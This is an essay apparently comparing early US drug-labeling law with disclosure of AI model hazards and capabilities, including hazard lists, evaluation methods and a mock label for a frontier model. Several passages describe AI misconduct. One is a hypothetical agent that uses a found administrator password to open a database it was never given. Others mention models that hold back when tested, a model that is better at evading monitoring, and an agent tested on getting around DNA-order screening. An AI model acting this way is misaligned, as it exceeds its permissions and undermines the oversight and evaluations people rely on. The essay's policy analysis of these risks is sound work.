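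FDA could act against the product only because of its name. The 1906 Act did not prohibit selling a poisonous medicine, and it did not list diethylene glycol among the substances a label had to disclose, so Massengill could lawfully leave it off. But "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the product contained none, so it was misbranded. The government made 25 seizures on that charge. If the firm had called the product a "solution", Ballentine writes, FDA would have had no legal authority to make sure it was returned. Walter Campbell, the head of FDA, complained of having to act on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding". Watkins killed himself, and the company's owner denied any responsibility. The company paid a fine of $16,800, according to Appalachian History's *A Deadly Mistake That Led to Safer Medicine* (2019).

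The list would have required the label of a genuine elixir to state how much alcohol, the ordinary solvent, it contained, but it did not require any disclosure of the lethal solvent.

The Massachusetts reformers' full list of contents might have saved some of these people, but such a list helps only readers who know which ingredient to worry about. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, so a suspicious doctor or druggist could have looked it up. But the firm's own chemist had missed those reports, and most buyers would not have recognized the chemical's name.

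### The 1938 Act

In 1933 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the 1906 Act. It would have required proprietary medicines to list their full formula on the label. Makers objected, much as they had in 1905, that this would be useless to the public and would destroy their property. Cavers traces the revisions that followed. The next version required only the names of active ingredients, in alphabetical order and without amounts. The one after that dropped the requirement. In 1935 the full formula came back, and the Senate again cut it down to active ingredients. In 1937 senators added a requirement to state the amounts of 19 specific drugs, and that compromise became law.

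The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed on June 25, 1938, replaced the 1906 list of drugs with two. The first has 17 habit-forming substances, including morphine, cocaine, codeine and barbituric acid. Their labels had to give the name, quantity and percentage, next to the words "Warning—May be habit forming". The 1906 label had given an amount and left the buyer to work out what it meant. Cavers thought this had been of some value to physicians but had seldom warned the user. The second list has 19 drugs whose amounts a maker had to state, whether or not they were active ingredients. It includes strychnine, mercury, arsenic, thyroid and amidopyrine, along with alcohol and acetanilid from the 1906 list.

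Copeland's first bill would also have let the Secretary of Agriculture, who then oversaw FDA, add substances to the habit-forming list to keep it current. Opponents of that section attacked this power most. By 1935 the Senate had removed it, and Congress never restored it. The Secretary could still designate only chemical derivatives of the listed substances, after an investigation showed that they were habit-forming. Even this required a public hearing with at least 30 days' notice, and an order based on substantial evidence from the hearing. The order normally could not take effect for another 90 days, and anyone it harmed could challenge it in court.

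Neither list includes radium or diethylene glycol. The new labeling rules would have required the maker of a radium drink to name the radium, since it was the active ingredient. But diethylene glycol was only the solvent in Massengill's elixir, so the firm could probably have left it off the label again.

Congress dealt with the elixir in a different part of the Act, Section 505, which barred firms from selling a new drug until they had filed an application. The application had to include reports of tests showing whether the drug was safe, a full list of its components and a full statement of its composition. It took effect after 60 days unless the Secretary postponed or refused it. The government therefore got the complete formula that makers had refused to print on labels for more than thirty years, while the public got a shorter version. Another provision made a drug misbranded if it was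 dangerous when used as the label directed. Cavers thought the earlier bills might not have prevented the elixir deaths, though they would have given FDA firmer ground for seizing the bottles. The application requirement, which was a response to the disaster, made firms responsible for looking for hazards in new drugs that nobody had yet thought to list.

### The lists for AI

California's SB 53 has a short fixed list inside its definition of "catastrophic risk". The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

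- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

New York and Illinois use much the same list. Only the legislatures can change it.

The EU's Code of Practice lists four risks that every signatory must assess for each model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks. They start from broad kinds of harm, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights, consider what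 the model can do and tends to do, and decide which of the resulting risks are systemic. The AI Office can promote a revision of the Code.

The companies' own frameworks are different again.

| List | Hazards named | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading control | California's legislature |
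| EU Code (July 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; others that a signatory identifies | The AI Office can promote a revision; signatories add risks for their own models |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; reasoning that could undermine human control | Google |
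| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; high-stakes sabotage by a model; automated research | Anthropic |

All five lists include chemical and biological weapons, but they agree on much less beyond that. OpenAI's first framework had a category for persuasion, which the company dropped in April 2025. Three months later the EU Code made manipulation one of its four named risks, and that September Google added it to its own list. Anthropic's policy has no formal threshold for hacking, though the company tests its models for hacking ability and reports the results. Because the headings reflect the companies' opinions as much as their models' capabilities, a buyer would need to read more than the headings to compare the models.

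OpenAI explains how it chooses hazards for its list, which Congress did not do in 1906. To join the main list, a hazard must be plausible, measurable and severe. Existing tools must not already make it possible, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI also studies a second group of hazards that do not yet meet these tests, including long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. These do not trigger the same safeguards. This is a sensible way to handle hazards that experts worry about but cannot yet measure, though OpenAI alone decides when one moves to the main list.

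### A test case: agents without permission

A hazard that became prominent in 2026 does not fit neatly under any of these headings. AI agents, which are models that use software and carry out long tasks on their own, were gaining access to computer systems they were not authorized to use. Suppose a company asks an agent to correct a billing error. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old file, uses it to open a customer database that nobody mentioned, and fixes the bill. No attacker is involved, and the person who assigned the task may even be pleased.

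SB 53's wording nearly covers this case. The agent has arguably evaded its user's control, and some prosecutors might call the login a cyberattack. But the law covers only risks of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, so a developer could know that its model behaved like this fairly often and decide that the behavior didn't meet the definition.

The company lists at the end of 2025 were little better. OpenAI's cybersecurity category measures skill at attacking computers, but an agent needs very little skill to type in a password it has found. Long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards are closer to the problem, but OpenAI put them in its secondary group. Google's entry on undermining human control concerns a model that reasons its way around its overseers, and the billing agent might be doing something much simpler. Anthropic's formal thresholds at the time covered weapons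 and AI research. It added sabotage in February 2026, but only sabotage serious enough to raise the odds of a global catastrophe.

The EU Code had the best coverage. Its "loss of control" category does not quite fit, since the company can still shut the agent down. But under the Code, signatories should also consider a model's tendencies and the tools it can reach as sources of risk. One of the tendencies it lists is "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard for legal duties. A conscientious signatory therefore had good reason to examine this behavior before 2026, though a less conscientious one could have examined it and concluded that it was not systemic.

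This gap has a different cause from the one that let the elixir through. No lawmaker in 1906 had diethylene glycol in mind, but AI researchers had worried for years about systems exceeding their permissions. The lists missed the ordinary form of the hazard mainly because they were written to cover catastrophes. An AI list drafted like section 8, with no minimum, might include "uses access that it was not given". A developer that had seen its model do this would then have to disclose it, even if it caused no damage.

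An entry like that describes what a model *tends* to do, though, while most of the others describe what it *can* do. A list limited to dangerous capabilities in the strict sense would leave that entry out.

### Fixed, updated or self-chosen

Short fixed lists have advantages, despite the example of the elixir. Everyone covered by the law answers the same questions, so buyers can compare products. A short list also lets buyers learn from what a label omits. Under Maine's bill, a label that mentioned none of the four listed drugs would have counted as the maker's warranty that the medicine contained none of them. No AI developer could sensibly give such a warranty about every harm a model might cause.

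A list also makes enforcement easier. Cavers says it was hard under the old Act to convince a jury that a seemingly tiny amount of poison in food was dangerous. Once the government could set a binding limit, it would only have to prove that the food exceeded it. Similarly, if an AI list named a capability, officials would not have to argue that it was dangerous enough to mention, but they would still have to prove that the model had it.

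Broad disclosure duties can use up effort on harmless products. Judge Mahoney (1944), in *Arner Co. v. United States*, described a drum of about 40,000 sugar-coated tablets made from sodium citrate, sodium bicarbonate and a plant extract such as cascara sagrada, a laxative. The government had seized it under the 1938 Act because its label lacked the names of the active ingredients and the required warnings and directions. A rule requiring AI developers to describe everything a model can do would produce many similar disputes and some very long documents.

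The main argument against a fixed list is that it goes out of date. Medicines changed more slowly than AI models do, yet the 1906 list was badly out of date by the 1930s. A legislature writing an AI list in 2024 might well have included persuasion, which OpenAI tracked at the time, and left out agents that exceed their permissions. It would then have needed a new statute to correct the list.

If developers choose what goes on the list, it can be updated quickly, and they usually see a new hazard before anyone else does. But they can also remove an entry when it becomes inconvenient, or define it so narrowly that their own models never meet the definition. SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify such changes but does not prevent them.

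A regulator with the power to add entries could keep a common list current. Copeland wanted this in 1933, and the objections he met would certainly return. Regulators also give in to industry pressure. In the spring of 1933 the Department of Agriculture tightened the limit on lead arsenate, a pesticide, on fruit, but the Secretary soon relaxed it after apple growers protested. AI developers could apply similar pressure, since they have at least as much influence in Washington as apple growers had.

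Even so, the best arrangement is probably a short list in the statute that a regulator can add to, under a stated test like OpenAI's and after a public hearing. The statute would set a minimum that no company could drop, and developers could argue at the hearing that a proposed entry was vague or impossible to test. Lawmakers would also need to let the regulator add hazards that are not variants of something already listed, a power Congress refused in 1938, because both the elixir's solvent and the wandering agent would have been hazards of this kind. The 1938 timetable would be too slow for AI, because notice and delay alone took about four months, long enough for a developer to release another model. But the 1938 Act also let the Secretary bring an order into force sooner in an emergency, if the order stated the findings that justified the hurry.

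## Measuring a capability and weighing an ingredient

Section 8 required the maker of a drug containing morphine to name it on the label and state its "quantity or proportion", which the maker could work out by weighing and arithmetic. Lawmakers who agreed on a list of AI hazards would still have to decide what a company must state about each one, and whether anyone outside the company could check it.

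### 305 grains to the ounce

The painkiller in the headache remedy Antikamnia was acetphenetidin, which chemists class as a derivative of acetanilid. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States of America v. Antikamnia Chemical Company* (1914) reproduces the label because the government thought the company should also have named acetanilid. The label declared 305 grains of acetphenetidin per ounce, on a one-ounce package of five-grain tablets.

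A grain is about 65 milligrams. The label did not specify which ounce the company meant. Assuming the ordinary commercial (avoirdupois) ounce of 437.5 grains, the arithmetic is short:

- 305 ÷ 437.5 = 0.697, so acetphenetidin made up about 70 percent of the tablet.
- 0.697 × 5 = 3.49, so a five-grain tablet contained roughly 3.5 grains, or 226 milligrams.

Druggists also used an apothecaries' ounce of 480 grains, which would lower the share to 64 percent and the dose to 3.2 grains. A buyer could have found out which ounce applied by counting the tablets, since a one-ounce package of five-grain tablets would hold 87 or 88 by the ordinary ounce and 96 by the apothecaries' ounce.

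The company also sold the tablets in two mixtures. The codeine version declared 296 grains of acetphenetidin and 18 of codeine sulphate per ounce, and the quinine version 165 grains of acetphenetidin. Someone who wanted less of the drug could see that the quinine tablets had a little over half as much. (The label gave no amount for the quinine, which was not on the list.)

Any competent chemist could check these figures by crushing some tablets, dissolving out the drug, drying it and weighing it. Two chemists working separately should have got nearly the same answer. The amount of drug in a tablet also had an upper limit, which was the weight of the tablet itself.

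### Inputs and effects

A drug maker added acetphenetidin on purpose and knew how much it had bought. AI developers, by contrast, choose the training data, the method and the amount of computing, and then find out what the model can do. They can aim for a skill such as programming, but a model that gets better at repairing flaws in software will probably get better at exploiting them too.

A capability is an effect rather than an input, so it is more like "puts an adult to sleep for six hours" than "contains morphine". How long a drug makes someone sleep depends on the person, the dose and what they have eaten.

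*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), a student note in the Washington University Law Review, compares the 1906 labels with SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, because both rules were based on what went into a product rather than on what it could do. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A rule like this can miss products that do similar things to the ones it covers. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the bill's threshold, and reportedly cost $6.3 million, but it beat frontier models from a few months earlier on one benchmark.

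The comparison is partly right, because grains and computing operations are both counts that a maker can look up in its own records, and neither depends on who does the testing. But a buyer who saw morphine on a label knew what kind of harm to expect, while 10^26 operations could produce a model that is good at virology or one that is good at tax law. The link between input and effect is also less stable in AI. A grain of morphine had much the same effect on a patient in 1907 as in 1897, whereas developers get more capability from the same computing as their methods improve, as the DeepSeek example shows.

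The two numbers also served different legal purposes. SB 1047 used computing power to decide which developers had duties. The 1906 Act set its coverage through its definition of a drug and its rules on interstate shipment, while Section 8's list determined what the label had to disclose. So a computing-power threshold isn't really equivalent to "305 grains", even though both measure inputs. A chemist could also analyze a bottle from any shop, but an outsider can't examine a finished model to find out how much computing went into it.

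Training data might be a better match for an ingredient, since a developer can find out whether it trained the model on papers about dangerous viruses. But "contains virology papers" would be a poor warning, because a model trained on those papers might learn little of use from them, and a model trained without them might still learn much of the same material from ordinary biology textbooks.

An early version of SB 1047 did try to regulate effects by covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the computing threshold. According to Lindsey, legislators had removed that clause by the summer of 2024 under political pressure.

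Unlike Section 8, the 1906 Act's provision on poisonous additives in food required the government to prove that the additive might make the food harmful, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Lexington Mill & Elevator Co.* (1914). The Court quoted Senator Weldon Heyburn, who had told his colleagues that whether something is a poison "depends on the quantity and the combination".

An AI label would therefore have to state an effect, which the 1906 label did not. The old list is still a good guide in one respect, because makers had to declare a listed ingredient whatever its purpose. They often used alcohol as a solvent or preservative, and had to declare it even when it was only there to dissolve the herbs in a tonic.

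AI skills also have both good and bad uses. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software is useful to the bank and to a thief. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a test that OpenAI reports in the biology section of the card for its newest models. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test how well a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. Any university laboratory would like a model that does well at this. A label that states the skill without calling it good or bad would spare officials that argument, as section 8 did with alcohol.

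### True and measured capability

A chemist who extracts a drug carelessly will leave some behind and report too little. AI testers can underreport a model's capabilities in the same way, but by a much larger margin. Some simple notation helps show why.

Take one task and one model. Let *E* be the set of all feasible elicitations, meaning every mix of prompts, tools and training that a user could realistically apply. Let *T* be the elicitations that testers actually tried, and let *s(e)* be how well the model really does under elicitation *e*. Then:

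- true capability = the highest *s(e)* for any *e* in *E*
- measured capability = the highest *s(e)* for any *e* in *T*

Everything the testers tried was feasible, so *T* lies inside *E*, and the highest value in *T* can't exceed the highest value in *E*. Measured capability therefore can't exceed true capability. Further testing can raise the measured figure but can't lower it.

Suppose a model solves 20 percent of a set of hacking exercises from a plain prompt, 45 percent when it can run its own code, and 60 percent after a week of extra training. A company that stops after the second test will report 45 percent, even though a user who spends a week training the model can get 60 percent, and perhaps more.

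A government laboratory can do things that a teenager with a laptop can't, so a label would have to state the budget that "feasible" assumes. The inequality applies only to what the model can really do. A reported score can be too high if the model guesses correctly by luck, finds a shortcut in the questions, or was trained on the answers, so testers can overestimate a capability as well as underestimate it.

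Chemists have a way of knowing when they are finished: they repeat the extraction until nothing more comes out. AI testers have no sign that is nearly as reliable. If a tenth method fails to raise the score, the model may have reached its limit, or the testers may have run out of ideas. (Some models also notice that they are in a test and could hold back.)

OpenAI first announced that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, then ran more evaluations and concluded on September 1, 2026, that it did. A label printed at the time of the first announcement would have needed the word "possibly". An honest AI label would generally need to put "at least" before a figure, which drug makers did not have to do when they listed a weight.

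### Four ways to measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It is easy to repeat and produces a number, so it comes closest to the chemist's assay. But the score depends on which questions or tasks the designers chose. If they drop the ten easiest questions, the score falls even though the model hasn't changed.

Benchmarks also change, whereas a grain weighed the same every year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because the policies, graders and datasets keep evolving. Models can also reach a benchmark's maximum score. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, reports a score of 100 percent on a cybersecurity test called ExploitBench. A later model could score no higher, even if it were twice as good at the same kind of work.

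In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to do something dangerous and describe how far they got. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. This is strong evidence because testers can check whether an attack works.

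Red-teaming in biology usually ends in a judgment. OpenAI, which released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, invited two leading pandemic scientists to question a version of the model without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for ideas. They judged that the model "shows weakness" at thinking up new biological threats, according to the system card, as quoted by Turner.

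OpenAI published this overall verdict but withheld the details, since specific findings could be dangerous. The precaution is sensible, but it prevents other scientists from repeating the exercise from the card. A drug label could disclose the amount of morphine in a syrup without teaching anyone how to make morphine. OpenAI's verdict also applies to a beginner's prompts, and a patient specialist might have got further.

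An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give both groups internet access and one group the model as well, and compare their results on the same task. OpenAI published an early example in January 2024, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the average score with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

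GPT-4 is long out of date, so we can learn little about current models from these numbers. The design is still the best match for what the public wants to know, which is whether a model makes a dangerous person more dangerous. But it is slow and expensive, and because researchers can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, they have to use a written plan or a harmless substitute. The answer also depends on who takes part, since a model that greatly expands what a student can do may add almost nothing for a professor.

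Companies use thresholds to reduce all of this evidence to a single label. OpenAI calls a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. But the company has also used the label as a precaution. In an old version of a 2025 system card, kept by ConductAtlas, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met this definition but was treating it as High anyway.

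This policy is good for choosing safeguards but awkward for a label, because "High" might mean that tests showed the capability or only that the company couldn't rule it out. A maker in 1907 who printed "morphine" on a bottle with none in it, just to be safe, would have broken the law. An AI label would need separate words for "found" and "not ruled out".

### The same model with and without safeguards

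The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its release, and the results show how much a figure can depend on the version that testers receive. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the group access on October 26. SecureBio sent preliminary findings four days later and a final report on November 13. OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

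The group compared several versions of the same underlying model. One had no biological safeguards. Another had the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model, but not the separate filters that check inputs and outputs. Others had all the safeguards that the released product would have.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical work with viruses, the first version without filters scored about 61 percent, compared with a baseline of 21.6 percent for human experts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test and modestly higher on another about human pathogens, but it did worse on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialized knowledge. If a law required a single number for biology, the new model would appear more or less capable than the old one depending on which test lawmakers picked.

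These scores leave out any question the model refused to answer. They estimate how much knowledge the model contains, and an ordinary customer might get much less of it.

The differences between versions were far larger on a test of whether an AI agent could get around the safety screening that suppliers apply to orders for synthetic DNA:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
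| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Filters off, first version | 2.1% |
| Filters off, updated version | 100% |
| Full safeguards | 100% |

The version without safeguards scored 69.8 percent on the task, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8 percent. After SecureBio reported that the first version without filters hardly ever refused, OpenAI supplied an update that always refused. This change happened within about two weeks, so the refusal rate is a very poor measure of what the underlying model can do. Even the first version's behavior was hard to interpret, because the model sometimes substituted a harmless input and kept helping, and SecureBio points out that such help could also apply to a harmful input.

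Section 8 based the label on what was in the package, which favors printing the 69.8 percent. SecureBio gives a practical reason to use the same figure: users may find a way around the filters, and a company may switch them off for trusted customers. But a label with only that figure would be unfair to a developer that had built good safeguards, and would mislead customers about the product they were getting. It is probably best to print both, as separate entries, with the capability measured without safeguards and the refusal rate measured with them.

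### What a test report has to include

A percentage score is nearly useless without the conditions of the test, and researchers have begun to agree on which conditions to report. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Under it, developers explain which threat a test is relevant to, how the test was built and graded, how testers elicited the model's abilities, how the model and a human comparison group performed, and how the results affected the developer's conclusion about risk.

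STREAM covers what companies write in their own model reports. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, is for transparent assessments by independent testers. SecureBio aims to follow AEF-1, and SecureBio's full technical report includes a review of the GPT-6.2 work against that standard.

Neither standard sets a pass mark or specifies which tests to use. Two companies could follow STREAM fully and still publish figures that nobody can compare, because they used different questions. A company that follows these standards is like a 1906 chemist who describes the scales and method used to weigh an ingredient. That description matters more for AI than it did for drugs, because the method affects the result so much.

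Human comparison groups are especially useful for general readers, most of whom can't tell whether 61 percent on a virology test is alarming. The score is easier to interpret alongside the experts' 21.6 percent. But a virologist can also do physical lab work, so the scores don't show that the model is three times as dangerous as a virologist.

Some results have no such standard. The GPT-6.2 card describes a simulated laboratory in which Astra had to modify three harmless organisms, handling samples and recovering from mistakes without guidance. The work would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. Turner quotes OpenAI's admission that it has no threshold yet for "concerning uplift" on this test. The company can report how much of the work the model completed, but readers can't tell whether that amount is concerning.

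### A label for GPT-6.2 Astra

How far could a developer get with a 1906-style label today? OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates the model in the three main categories of the company's Preparedness Framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the ratings along with the main points of the card's safety overview. With one line for each hazard, and SecureBio's score added for biology, the label would look something like this:

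| Hazard | Entry | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | High (joint rating with chemical weapons); about 61% on a virology test, experts 21.6% | Company level; share of answered questions that were correct |
| Chemical weapons | High (joint rating with biological weapons) | Company level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No rating | None |
| Cyberattacks | Critical | Company level |
| AI self-improvement | High | Company level |
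| Manipulation of large populations | No rating | None |
| Evading human oversight | Better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests | Comparison with an older model |
| Using access it was not given | No separate rating; similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests | Comparison with an older model |

Four of the eight lines have a level, so a reader can see at a glance that OpenAI considers the model a serious hazard in cybersecurity. But only the biology line has anything like a quantity, and that figure comes from an outside group.

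The levels are coarse. GPT-6 Astra had already reached Critical, the top of OpenAI's scale, so there is no higher rating for a more capable model. In November OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, as the most capable it had released for cybersecurity tasks, and rated both Critical. A buyer couldn't tell from the label which of the two is better at hacking, just as a buyer couldn't have compared the Antikamnia company's three products if each had been labeled only "strong". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes that Astra and Sol also share their ratings in biology and chemistry, and differ only in self-improvement.

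Biology and chemistry share one rating, so a model could be rated "High" when it is excellent at one and mediocre at the other, and readers would not know which. Under Section 8, by contrast, a maker could not have declared opium and chloroform as a single entry.

Outsiders also have trouble checking a model's capability level. Mowshowitz read the biology results and found that scores had fallen slightly on the tests for High and risen slightly on those for Critical. He thought the model probably didn't deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he wasn't confident. If a careful reader of the whole card can't settle the rating, a customer who sees only a one-word label can't check it.

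The self-improvement line has the strangest unit. OpenAI's April 2025 framework compares the High level to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, which is hard to measure, though easy to picture. Astra is the first model at this level that the company has released to the public, and Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that the model reached it rather than avoiding the issue. A label rule with a vague unit depends on that kind of candor, because a less forthcoming company could have argued that its model fell just short of a mid-career engineer.

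The two lines without a rating mean only that OpenAI has none to report, because neither hazard is in its framework's main categories. If a medicine label in 1907 left out morphine, by contrast, the bottle should have contained none. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses nuclear and radiological weapons together with chemical and biological ones, so a developer can report something on that line if it chooses, although Google's grouping is even broader than OpenAI's.

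The last two lines are about what the model tends to do, and the overview reports them as comparisons. GPT-6.2 Astra is about as well behaved as GPT-6 Astra on most tests. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra had received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. A tonic maker could not have met the 1906 rule by comparing a tonic's opium content with that of earlier versions, because the label had to state the amount.

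Tendencies may be easier to put on a label than capabilities. A developer that has run 54,000 tasks can count the flagged incidents and print a rate, such as the number of times per thousand tasks that the model used access it had not been given. The rate would vary with the tasks, so regulators could specify which tasks to use.

The same approach would improve the other lines. A statute could require each entry to include a task, the conditions, the result and a human comparison. The virology entry might be: "At least 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, filters off, refused questions excluded; experts 21.6 percent." This is clumsier than "305 grains", but another laboratory with the same access could check it, and a reader could compare it with a rival model's entry.

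For that to work, a regulator would have to choose one test for each line of the label and make every developer use it. Developers would then have a reason to train their models to do well or badly on that test, whichever looked better, so the regulator would have to keep some questions secret. It would also have to replace each test as scores approached 100 percent, and results from the new test couldn't be compared with those on older labels.

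## Altered drugs and altered models

The government seized Antikamnia tablets even though their label gave the amount of the main ingredient to the grain. Before the 1906 Act, the company made the tablets mostly from acetanilid, which section 8 lists. After the Act, it switched its American products to acetphenetidin, a close chemical relative that doctors also called phenacetin, and advertised them as free of acetanilid. Other firms made the same change, and State Medical Examining and Licensing Boards' *A Handbook of Useful Drugs* notes that acetphenetidin frequently replaced acetanilid in headache remedies after the Act passed.

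### The seizure and the 1909 test

In 1910 a federal marshal seized 93 packages of tablets at the Wholesale Drug Exchange in Washington: 20 plain, 63 with codeine and 10 with quinine. The government sued the goods, as seizure law allowed, and the company came forward as their owner.

After the amount of acetphenetidin, each label listed drugs that the package did not contain. The list on the plain tablets named every substance in section 8 except alcohol, plus a few others such as arsenic and strychnine. It included both "acetanilid" and "antifebrin", two names for the same drug. Someone who had read about deaths from acetanilid would probably have found the list reassuring.

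The government argued that the label should have identified acetphenetidin as a derivative of acetanilid. It also argued that the words "no acetanilid" were false and misleading, because they implied that the tablets contained no derivative of acetanilid either. (It could have made the same complaint about the codeine tablets, whose label denied morphine and opium. Codeine occurs in opium, and chemists can make it from morphine.)

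The Attorney General had defined "derivative" in an opinion of January 15, 1909. A drug was a derivative if recognized authorities in chemistry would regard it as obtained from a listed substance "by actual or theoretical substitution". Substitution means swapping one part of a molecule for another. For example, replacing one hydrogen atom in acetanilid with an ethoxyl group (two carbon atoms, five hydrogen and one oxygen) produces acetphenetidin.

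The word "theoretical" meant that the test applied even if nobody carried out the swap. A factory could make acetphenetidin without starting from acetanilid, and *Acetaminophen and pregnancy* mentions a cheap source, a waste product of aniline dye manufacture. If the test had depended on how the drug was actually made, a maker could have avoided it by using a different method.

On January 27, 1910, the Department of Agriculture announced an amended Regulation 28 that listed acetphenetidin by name under acetanilid. A maker declaring a derivative now had to give both its trade name and the name of the listed substance, "so as to indicate clearly" how the two were related. Antikamnia could have complied by adding "a derivative of acetanilid" to its label.

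### The Supreme Court's decision

The company argued that its label was literally true. The tablets contained acetphenetidin in the stated amount, and the government did not allege that they contained any acetanilid. The company also argued that Section 8 required labels to state the quantity of a derivative but did not mention naming its parent substance, and that three cabinet secretaries could not add a duty Congress had left out. The trial court and the Court of Appeals agreed.

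The company's lawyers told the Supreme Court that they had reviewed 2,350 judgments under the Act and found no other case in which the government charged anyone with breaking a regulation rather than the Act itself. They also claimed that the Solicitor General had admitted there could be no prosecution without Regulation 28. If so, they argued, the regulation must have added to the law.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts on January 5, 1914. Justice Joseph McKenna started from the Act's purpose, which was to keep food and drugs pure and to tell buyers what they were getting. The listed drugs were notorious, so their names were enough to warn buyers. A derivative would probably share its parent drug's qualities, but few buyers would recognize its name. If a maker could print only the derivative's name, the law would have "provided a means for its defeat by the easy device of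 mysterious names".

McKenna accepted that the secretaries could only administer the Act, not extend it. But he held that the regulation added nothing to the Act, because section 8 itself required the parent's name. Without that name, the warning would be incomplete. He also thought the burden was small, since makers "surely know what they make or vend" and only had to put that knowledge on the label.

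The wording of section 8 is less clear than McKenna made it sound. It requires the "quantity or proportion" of a derivative, which the company had printed, and he inferred the requirement to name the parent drug from the Act's purpose. Courts might not read an AI rule so generously, so its drafters would do better to state explicitly that disclosures must name the parent model.

The Court did not decide whether "no acetanilid" was misleading. McKenna described that charge and the company's answer to it, but all of his reasons concern the label's failure to name the parent drug. He ordered the lower courts to overrule the company's objections to the government's complaint. Those objections covered both charges, so the charge about the denial also survived and went back to the lower courts. Anyone who cites the case to show that a literally true denial can be misbranding is relying on an argument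 that the government made and the Court did not address.

### How well the parent's name warned buyers

McKenna assumed that a derivative would be about as harmful as its parent. That was only partly right for acetphenetidin (phenacetin). *The Harmful Effects of Acetanilide, Antipyrin, and Phenacetin* (1909) summarizes a Bureau of Chemistry survey of 925 physicians about the headache drugs they used. The physicians reported 614 poisonings and 16 deaths from acetanilid, compared with 95 poisonings and 7 deaths from phenacetin, although they used phenacetin more. The survey did not count doses, so it can't give a rate for either drug, but naming the parent on the label seems to have overstated the immediate danger. The handbook advised similar caution with a drug "supposed to be somewhat safer".

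Acetphenetidin also had a hazard that no one inferred from the name "acetanilid". Doctors linked the drug to kidney disease after it had been on open sale for nearly fifty years, and it left the market.

*Misbranding of Cachets Algocratine* describes a 1939 case involving 224 boxes of a French remedy whose labeling included the required words, "phenacetin, a derivative of acetanilid". The government had them destroyed because the product was dangerous to health when taken as directed. It also contained aminopyrine (another name for the amidopyrine in Peralga), so phenacetin may not have been the main problem. Either way, buyers could learn the parent drug from the labeling, but not whether the product was safe.

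### Fine-tuning, distillation, new versions and tools

AI developers and users change models far more often than drug makers changed their formulas. They have four common ways of doing it:

- Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.
- In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The new model may pick up many of the old one's skills without containing any of its weights.
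- A developer releases a new version of its own model, sometimes after a great deal of additional training and sometimes after very little.
- A developer or customer gives a model new tools, such as a web browser or a laboratory's ordering system, and leaves the weights alone.

Section 8 uses two words for altered drugs, "derivative" and "preparation", and "preparation" better describes a model with added tools. A tincture of opium still contains opium, but in a different form. Similarly, a model given a browser keeps the same weights but may be able to do much more.

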